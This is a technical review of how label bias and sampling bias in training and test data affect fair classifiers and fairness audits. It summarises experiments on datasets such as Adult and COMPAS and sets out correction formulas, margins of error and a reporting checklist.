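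The overshoot from the weights is harder to explain. Favier and colleagues attribute it to the same cause, but they also say the weights dealt with sampling bias and failed on label bias, as their theory predicts. The two statements can't both be true of the same curves. The runs with sampling bias also contained a fixed 20% label bias, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the running example with both biases, the weights would give strong applicants a score of 68% in B and 76% in A, so B would still be slightly behind.

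### A follow-up with other remedies

In a differently designed simulation, Favier and colleagues drew each person's group and label independently, which made the base rates equal, and then generated each feature from the group and label. People with the same features could therefore have different chances of a positive label depending on their group. The researchers added increasing amounts of either bias, trained models on the biased data, tested them on the fair data and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

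Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against a second model that predicts people's group from the classifier's output. It performed best of all the methods under label bias, but under sampling bias it disadvantaged one group, which again fits the theory.

The Disparate Impact Remover, which adjusts each feature separately to make the groups look alike, was affected less by increasing bias than the other methods. Favier and colleagues suspect that their simulation gave it an advantage, because they had also generated each feature separately. Real features such as education and experience are related, so this result may not carry over to real data.

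Kamiran and Calders's weights did worse than expected against sampling bias, the problem they should suit best. Favier and colleagues have no theoretical explanation, but suggest that the random forest they trained may respond less to weights than other models do. This is plausible because a random forest combines many decision trees, and each tree often keeps splitting the records until every final group has only one label. Counting those records more heavily then doesn't change the label the tree predicts for that group. A company that plans to use weights should make sure its model responds to them, for example by limiting how far the trees can split.

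### Removing people and flipping labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared the two kinds of corruption most directly. They used seven datasets and split one of them, Adult, both by gender and by marital status, which gave eight combinations of dataset and group. They either removed members of the disadvantaged group at random or changed some of its positive labels to negative, and repeated each training run ten times. The models optimised accuracy, had no fairness constraint and did not receive the group as an input.

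The table shows the equal-opportunity gap on test data without added bias. The gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the first column. The last column gives the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other features.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No bias added | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | 80% of positives flipped | AUC for group |
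|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.52* | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.62* | 0.99 |
| Compas, African-American defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62* | 0.98 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
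| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.40* | 1.00 |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.21* | 0.89 |

Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in the Adult dataset widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Women make up 32% of the dataset and 11% of women have a positive label, so the flips changed about 0.7% of the records.

The threshold formula from the second section explains most of this. Random removal leaves the threshold at 0.50. If the model can recognise the group, a flip rate of 0.2 raises it to 0.63, and a rate of 0.8 raises it to 2.5, which nobody can reach. In the Adult dataset, the true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.40 and then to 0.07, while the rate for men stayed at about 0.6.

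On the chest X-rays, a positive label means a disease is present, so a low true positive rate means missed diagnoses. Without added bias, the model found 46% of disease cases in men and 44% in women, averaged across diseases. When the researchers removed all women from the training data, it still found 39% of women's cases. When they instead flipped 80% of women's positive labels to negative, it found 18%, and when they flipped all of them, it found 3%.

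The removal results do not show that sampling bias is harmless in general. Ceccon and colleagues removed people regardless of their label, so they did not test a filter that discards mainly successful members, like the one in the running example.

Their "unbiased" test sets are only random samples of the original dataset, so they keep any bias it already had. If 20% of a group's true positives already had negative labels, flipping 20% of the recorded positives would bring the total flip rate to 36%. The experiment measures the effect of adding bias, so the first column is not necessarily a fair starting point.

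### When features reveal the group

Label bias widened the gap most where the other features made group membership easy to predict. To test this link, Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the group. As group membership became harder to predict, flipped labels affected the gap less, especially on the Adult dataset.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean less harm. On Compas, where a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend, race is relatively hard to predict from the features. Flipping 80% of African-American defendants' positive labels produced a gap of only 0.21, but it cut their true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.11 and white defendants' rate from 0.85 to 0.33. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, ended up with rates of 0.01 and 0.03. Its gap was only 0.02, but it missed almost all the defendants who did not reoffend.

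The theory predicts this too. When a model can't distinguish the groups, it averages their labels, so the label bias affects everyone with the same features. In the running example this does no harm, because B is only a quarter of the applicants. If B were 60% of the applicants and the flip rate were 0.8, only 42% of strong applicants would have positive labels, and a model without group membership as an input would reject them all. An auditor should therefore check each group's true positive rate as well as the gap between them.

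### Leaving out a mislabelled group

In all eight rows of the table, leaving the group out of training altogether gives a gap no larger than training on its records with 20% of positives flipped. The "all removed" column applies whatever the flip rate, because an absent group has no labels to flip.

Ceccon and colleagues compare the two options in a separate table and list two exceptions, Compas and the X-rays. Their other results contradict that list. On the X-rays, for example, the gap was 0.06 without women and 0.09 when women were included with 20% of their positive labels flipped.

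Except in the X-ray data, the groups' own true positive rates were also lower when the model was trained on mislabelled records than when it was trained on no records from the group. For unmarried people in Adult, the rate was 0.22 with the mislabelled records and 0.37 without any of the group's records. For African-American defendants, it was 0.55 and 0.72. For women in the X-ray data, the two rates were practically equal, at 0.40 and 0.39.

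Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and a model can also raise its true positive rate by predicting positive more often, which produces more false positives. The differences therefore only modestly support the earlier point that adding records with the same faulty labels may not help a group.

### Both biases together

Few of these experiments combine the two biases in a way that resembles a real dataset. Ceccon and colleagues present the comparison above as a joint test, but it includes only complete removal and no removal, so no group is both partly missing and partly mislabelled.

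Wick and colleagues combined the two biases by holding label bias at 20% while increasing sampling bias. The penalty on unlabelled records worked despite both, which fits the theory, because correct selection rates are equal in the population regardless of bias in the training labels. The penalty depended on equal base rates and on unlabelled data without sampling bias, and the simulation provided both.

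Neither experiment covers the case from the section on constraints where the two biases hide each other and the recorded base rate looks right.

### Comparing fair classifiers

A company choosing from a software toolkit might prefer a method that works under many conditions. Sharma and colleagues tested nine methods on four real datasets and a synthetic one. They combined ten values of b+ with ten of b-, both ranging from 0.1 to 1, and separately tried ten flip rates from 0 to 0.9. They ran each of these 110 settings five times and measured accuracy and fairness on uncorrupted test data.

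Many of the fair classifiers became much less accurate or less fair as the bias increased. On COMPAS, the results for the prejudice remover method were too poor to fit on the plots. Plain logistic regression was reasonably stable and often fairer than methods designed for fairness. This is less surprising because moderate sampling bias often doesn't harm ordinary training.

Three methods were consistently stable:

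- Kamiran and Calders's weights;
- Jiang and Nachum's reweighting algorithm;
- exponentiated gradient, which imposes a fairness constraint by training a series of reweighted classifiers and choosing among them at random.

The last two usually left smaller gaps between groups than Kamiran and Calders's weights did. Grid search, a version of exponentiated gradient that picks a single classifier, was very unstable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when data are biased.

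The running example shows why Kamiran and Calders's weights can work despite such strong bias. At a flip rate of 0.9, only 8% of B's strong applicants have positive labels. The weights multiply their odds by 12, raising their score to 51%, just enough for the model to select them. If b+ is 0.1 and no negatives are missing, the weights raise their score from 29% to 76%. The decisions are right in both cases, although the probabilities are badly wrong in the first. Sharma and colleagues used logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which also supports the idea that the random forest caused the weak result in the other simulation.

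Stability is a limited standard, however. A classifier that rejected everyone would be perfectly stable and show no gap between groups, so the comparison also includes average error. A small gap can also hide avoidable mistakes. Sharma and colleagues trained exponentiated gradient with equalized odds, the constraint that led to 360 avoidable errors in group A under the running example's label bias. The classifier in that example has equal true positive rates across groups, but its false positive rates differ by 17 percentage points. The comparison's main fairness measure averages the two gaps, so the classifier would score only 0.09.

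These experiments never combine flipped labels with missing records, so a company whose data may have both should run its own test. It could flip more labels and remove more records in the patterns it suspects are already there, then check whether its preferred method corrects the added bias.

### How much data the recovery theorem needs

Akpinar and colleagues used their software sandbox to see how much data it takes for Blum and Stangl's theorem to hold in practice. They simulated a population in which group B made up 20% and the best classifier was wrong 40% of the time. They then deleted some of group B's positives and trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under equalized odds. They measured agreement, the share of people in the test data for whom the trained model and the best classifier made the same decision.

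| Training records | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

The theorem predicts 100% agreement with the best classifier at every level of bias, and the results approach that as the data grow. But in the smallest dataset, deleting 90% of B's positives left about 33 records from B, and the model agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of B's members.

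With 3,000 records, the unconstrained model was more accurate than the constrained one when no more than 20% of B's positives were missing. According to the theory, this is because ordinary training with an irreducible error of 0.4 goes wrong only when more than a third of the positives are missing.

With 30,000 records, though, the constrained model did better at almost every level of bias, including some where ordinary training should in theory also succeed. The type of model is probably the cause. In the simulation, the chance of a positive label jumps from 40% to 60% at the boundary between people the best classifier rejects and those it selects. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve to that jump, so even a small loss of positives can shift its boundary.

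The simulation's irreducible error of 0.4 is also very high, so the labels carry little information about the best rule. A company with more predictable outcomes would probably need fewer records.

Akpinar and colleagues then broke the theorem's assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training records:

- When the best classifier selected 80% of A and 50% of B, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42% of B's members, worse than tossing a coin.
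- When they removed members of B at random, agreement within B stayed above 90% for smaller losses but fell to 69% once 99% of the group was gone.
- When they gave the two groups different rates of wrong labels, agreement within B fell as the rates moved apart.

The unequal base rates and wrong labels caused the harm that the theory predicts. All these runs used equalized odds, so they don't test equal opportunity, the constraint that the theory supports using to counter one-way label bias.

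In this simulation, the two groups had very different best rules, so the other group's records could not replace B's. Even so, randomly removing B's records caused serious harm only when about 60 of its 6,000 training records were left. The model was simple, and one with more parameters would need more records from B to learn B's rule.

### Newer injection studies

Recent experiments also give little reason to expect one remedy to work everywhere. Zhang and colleagues tested Fair-BADS, which learns weights from a small trusted set, against four competing methods on the UTKFace photographs. At an injected label bias of 0.2, all four competitors had wider equal-opportunity gaps than ordinary training, from 0.10 to 0.15 against 0.09. At a bias of 0.4, their gaps ranged from 0.29 to 0.30, about the same as ordinary training's.

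*FairSelect* (2026) presents a framework for testing fairness methods at several stages of building a model, alone and in combination. On synthetic data, the methods behaved as their designers intended. But overall, only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, and many had no benefit or widened the gaps between subgroups. Combining methods sometimes helped. Success in a controlled simulation therefore does not justify using a method on real data without testing it there.

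Changing labels on purpose can also help someone question an individual decision. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) starts with one person's prediction and searches for a small set of training labels that would reverse it if changed. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method uses a simpler model to rank labels by their estimated influence on the prediction, and also ranks them by how similarly their training examples and the person's data activate the neural network. A rejected applicant from group B could use such a search to find out whether a few of the manager's doubtful ratings had decided the outcome. The search can't show that those ratings were wrong, but the company could use the results to decide which ones to have reviewed first.

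## Measuring fairness when the test data are biased too

Companies usually test a model on records they set aside before training. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that a test set chosen at random is likely to have the same bias as the training data. The experimenters in the previous section avoided this by corrupting only the training data, but a company has no uncorrupted records to test on.

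Suppose the company tests two classifiers on a random fifth of the mislabelled records. On average, the classifier that rejects everyone in group B matches 77.5% of the recorded labels, and the best classifier matches 77.0%. They match 72.5% and 80% of the true labels, respectively. A larger test set would only make the company more confident in choosing the worse classifier.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found a similar reversal in real data. Their dataset has two labels for each of 856 students: a person's guess at how the student would do and the student's actual result. They trained models on the guesses, using several fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the results, and the methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the results. The dataset is small and the results may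 also contain some bias, but a company that had only the guesses would have chosen the wrong method.

Sampling bias can also make a classifier fail a fairness test that it would pass on the true population. On the sampled records, the best classifier selects 50% of A and 38% of B, a ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. In the true population, it selects half of each group. The classifier trained with demographic parity passes with a ratio of 1 but makes 81 more errors on the true population.

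### Which measurements to trust

As the earlier table of rates showed, B's recorded true positive rate is correct under both biases, provided that labels flip only from positive to negative and that neither flips nor omissions depend on the features. Under those conditions, the classifier that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of 0 in B and 0.80 in A, so the disparity is visible even on the mislabelled test set.

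The true positive rate isn't enough on its own, since a classifier that selects everyone scores 1 in both groups. Under label bias, the company should report the selection rate as well. If two classifiers find the same share of a group's positives, the one that selects fewer people has fewer false positives. Under label-dependent sampling, it is better to add the false positive rate instead, because the selection rate measured on the test data is wrong.

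Random labelling errors can also distort an audit, even when they are equally common in every group. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, kept each model fixed and flipped some test labels at random. In one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. On every dataset, the smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's.

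### Correcting the other measurements

For label-dependent sampling, the company can weight the test records by the inverse of their retention rates, as it would in training. If it knows B's true base rate, it can skip the weights and calculate the other measures from the two rates that are still correct:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

precision = base rate × true positive rate / selection rate

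error rate = base rate × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Correcting the base rate in B to 0.5 raises the best classifier's selection rate there from 0.38 to 0.50 and its precision from 0.63 to 0.80. It also raises the error rate of rejecting everyone in B from 30% to 50%.

Correcting for label bias requires the flip rate, v. Fogliato and colleagues give conversions for the case where errors depend only on the true label and positives are the only labels that flip. The true positive rate needs no correction. Dividing the recorded base rate and the recorded precision by 1 − v gives the true ones. If H is the true base rate minus the recorded one, which is the share of the group with hidden positive labels, then

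true false positive rate = (share selected and recorded negative − H × true positive rate) / (1 − true base rate)

In group B, the best classifier selects 364 recorded negatives out of 1,400 people, or 0.26. The true base rate is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so H is 0.2. The false positive rate is therefore (0.26 − 0.16)/0.5 = 0.20, instead of the recorded 0.37. With the corrected rates, the error formula gives 20% for the best classifier and 50% for rejecting everyone in B, which ranks them correctly.

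These corrections are only as accurate as the estimate of v. An estimate of 0.3 would put the false positive rate at 0.28, and an estimate of 0.5 would put it at 0.05. The company should report the result for the whole plausible range of v.

If both biases are present, the company should start by correcting the one that entered the data later. In Blum and Stangl's model, people drop out of the data before labels flip, so the company should correct the labels first and then the sampling.

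### How few wrong labels can explain a gap

Often nobody knows the flip rate, or the errors may depend on features. Fogliato and colleagues use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how many wrong labels it would take to change an audit's conclusion. In their criminal-justice setting, a positive label means a person reoffended, and the main concern is that police may miss more reoffending by white people. They therefore assume that every recorded reoffence is real but that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested.

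The analyst sets the number of hidden reoffenders at h. If the classifier gave k of them a high score, then

true positive rate = (recorded true positives + k) / (recorded positives + h)

false positive rate = (recorded false positives − k) / (recorded negatives − h)

precision = (recorded true positives + k) / (everyone with a high score)

The lowest and highest possible values of k give the limits for each rate. The analyst then raises h until the rate for Black defendants falls within the limits for white defendants. At that point, label errors alone could explain the gap.

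Fogliato and colleagues applied this analysis to COMPAS and to sentencing data from Pennsylvania, and concluded that even small biases in the recorded labels can cast doubt on an audit's findings. The COMPAS counts that the newsroom ProPublica published in 2016 show how much the effect of label bias depends on the fairness measure.

| Defendants | High score, reoffended | High score, no recorded reoffence | Low score, reoffended | Low score, no recorded reoffence |
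|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Black | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 |

Precision is 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The gap would disappear if 33 of the 349 white defendants in the second column had reoffended without being arrested. Those 33 are 1.3% of all white defendants. If hidden reoffenders were as likely to have a high score as recorded ones, closing the gap would take about 63 of them, or 2.6% of all white defendants.

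Hidden reoffending among white defendants is a much weaker explanation for the gaps in error rates. The false positive rate is 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants. Closing that gap would take about 710 hidden reoffenders, or 29% of white defendants, all with low scores. The share of reoffenders with a low score is 48% for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants, and no number of hidden white reoffenders could close that gap. Even if all 349 white defendants with high scores and no recorded reoffence had reoffended, the white figure would still be 35%. An auditor should therefore be cautious about the precision gap but can be more confident in the two error-rate gaps, provided that the label errors go only one way.

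### Limits for other kinds of bias

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of analysis. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the bias arose, sets a maximum for its size and adds any other assumptions. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that fit the records. It needs only each person's group, label and prediction, and it can handle wrong labels and people missing from the data at the same time.

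The method reproduced the limits that Fogliato and colleagues had derived for COMPAS. The limits changed when the auditor instead assumed that all the errors were false convictions. They became much narrower when the auditor assumed that label errors did not depend on features, and the auditor could then calculate the false negative rate exactly. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can create false confidence, so they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others to see which ones most affect the result.

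Across 14 common fairness datasets, demographic parity was the measure least affected by bias, and measures based on precision were the most affected. For a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult dataset, the possible gap reached its maximum even when only 5% of labels could be wrong and 5% of the population could be missing.

That is a worst case, and it partly reflects how few positives a group can have. Women with a positive label make up only about 3.6% of the Adult dataset, so if the groups are men and women, errors in 5% of labels could affect every one of those women. The result means that the auditor has to know something about where the errors fall, not that a 5% error rate would normally make an audit useless.

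Information about features can narrow the limits, as *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) notes for a related problem. In the mislabelled data, the earlier limits for B's true positive rate were 0.48 and 0.88. Suppose the company is sure that at most 85% of strong applicants and at most 30% of weak ones do well. Then between 154 and 259 of the hidden positives must be strong, so the rate is between 0.70 and 0.85.

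A company that only has to choose between two models needs even less information. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) suggests that it may be possible to ignore label errors wherever the two models make the same decision. In the running example, the best classifier and the one that rejects everyone in B disagree only about B's 700 strong applicants, of whom 336 have positive labels and 364 have negative ones. If the positive labels are right, the best classifier is more accurate as long as at least 15 of the negative ones are wrong. A blind check of 50 randomly chosen negative labels would find about 31 wrong, which is more than enough.

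### Margins of error for small groups

Even with perfect labels, a small group's results are uncertain. The approximate 95% margin for a true positive rate p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of positives in the group, not the number of people. A rate of 0.80 has a margin of about 14 points if it comes from 30 positives and about 4.5 points if it comes from 300. Comparing a group of 30 positives with one of 300 gives a margin of 15 points for the gap, so a measured gap of 10 points could easily be chance.

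Both biases widen the margin of error by reducing the number of recorded positives. A random fifth of B's accurate records would contain about 140 positives, for a margin of 6.6 points. A fifth of the mislabelled data would contain 84, for a margin of 8.6 points, and a fifth of the sampled data would contain 60, for a margin of 10.1 points.

The simple formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model finds all ten of a group's positives, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 72% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, uses this interval for such rates. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is a common alternative, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it is unreliable for extremely small samples.

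An auditor who combines attributes gets smaller groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. A gap of 20 points with a margin of 15 would score 5, and a gap of 10 points with the same margin would score zero, even if the gap was real.

A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model is fair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) shows that the result for a small group often depends on whether fairness or unfairness has to be proved. With 24 of 30 positives selected, the company could not rule out a true positive rate of 0.70 or one of 0.90, so an auditor would pass the model only if they presumed it fair. The company should call such a result unresolved and report the smallest gap that the test would have detected four times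 out of five. With 30 positives in one group and 300 in the other, that gap is about 21 percentage points.

None of these intervals accounts for bias. If the test set had a million records with the same labelling errors, B's measured false positive rate would still be 0.37, which is wrong, and its interval would be very narrow.

### Building a reference sample for evaluation

A reference sample can address both problems if the company draws it from the application log rather than from the files that passed the filter, because correcting labels doesn't restore the applicants who were filtered out. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that testing on the wrong population can shift a fairness measure by as much as the distance between the two populations. In the running example, strong applicants make up 50% of B but 38% of its sampled records, and the best classifier's selection rate is off by the same 12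 points.

Even the full log may be too narrow. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm where women know not to apply. The firm could appear to treat its applicants fairly because its past discrimination has already changed who applies. The company should therefore say whether its results describe the people who apply or everyone who might.

Within each group, the company should choose people at random. Balancing the sample by label to get enough positives can hide unfairness. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared test sets of 512 people from the Adult dataset, some balanced by group and label and others drawn at random. Measured fairness was better on the balanced sets in 77.8% of the comparisons. If the company selects some kinds of people more often, it should record the selection probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

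It can safely sample different numbers of applicants from each group, because it calculates the rates within each group. Suppose it can get 600 trusted labels, half of the applicants in each group are positive, and the true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups.

| How the company spends 600 labels | Positives in A | Positives in B | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 225 | 75 | 10.5 points |
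| Equally | 150 | 150 | 9.1 points |
| All on B, using the existing test labels for A | 420 | 300 | 5.9 points |

The last option is best if A's records are accurate, but a small sample of A's labels is worth checking before the company relies on them. Positives are often rarer than this. If only 10% of B's applicants were positive, the company would need about 3,000 labels to get 300 positives.

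Trusted labels require the blind review described earlier, which can be slow. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, cite estimates that labelling one medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, so 600 images would take 20 to 150 hours.

Gao and Gronsbell's method, Infairness, measures fairness more precisely with the same number of labels. It uses the labelled people in each group to estimate how the outcome depends on the model's score and other available information. It then predicts the outcome for a much larger unlabelled set and calculates the fairness measures from those predictions. In audits of health records and medical images, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, as doubling the number of labels would. A margin of error of 4.5 points would fall to about 3.2.

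The estimates remain valid in large samples even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as that model includes the original score and the yes-or-no decision. But the company must choose the people to label at random from the same population as the unlabelled set, so Infairness can't repair a biased pool of applicants. In the mislabelled data, the company could use the recorded labels as extra information, because even faulty labels help to predict the true ones.

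Blind review can't supply the outcomes missing from selective labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes how selective labels distort tests of fraud detection. If a bank counts every account it refused to open as fraudulent, its test will treat all those refusals as correct. As in training, the remedy is to accept a few applicants at random.

The company should use the trusted labels for evaluation before it considers training on them. Adding 600 records to several thousand may improve the model a little, but the company couldn't tell without a separate test. If it also needs trusted labels to estimate flip rates or sampling weights, it should split the sample and keep one part untouched until it has chosen a model. Otherwise the same chance errors could affect both the correction and the test of that correction.

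### A checklist for reporting

Every report should give the number of positives in each group, a margin of error for each rate and the population that the results describe. What else it should include depends on which bias is suspected.

| Suspected bias | Report as recorded | Correct first | Also state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias, known flip rate | True positive rate, selection rate | False positive rate, precision, accuracy | The range of plausible flip rates, and why errors shouldn't depend on features |
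| Label bias, unknown flip rate or errors that depend on features | Selection rate | Give limits for every measure that uses labels | How many hidden positives would close the gap |
| Label-dependent under-sampling | True and false positive rates | Selection rate, precision, accuracy | The source of the base rate or weights |
| Feature-dependent sampling | Success rates among people with the same features | True and false positive rates, selection rate | Which kinds of people are missing entirely |
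| Uniform under-sampling | All rates within each group | Overall rates, using population shares | The smallest gap the test could detect |
| Selective labels | Selection rate among all applicants | Every measure that uses outcomes | How many outcomes are unknown, and how the test treats them |
| One-way label bias and label-dependent sampling | True positive rate | All other measures, undoing the later bias first | Which bias came first |
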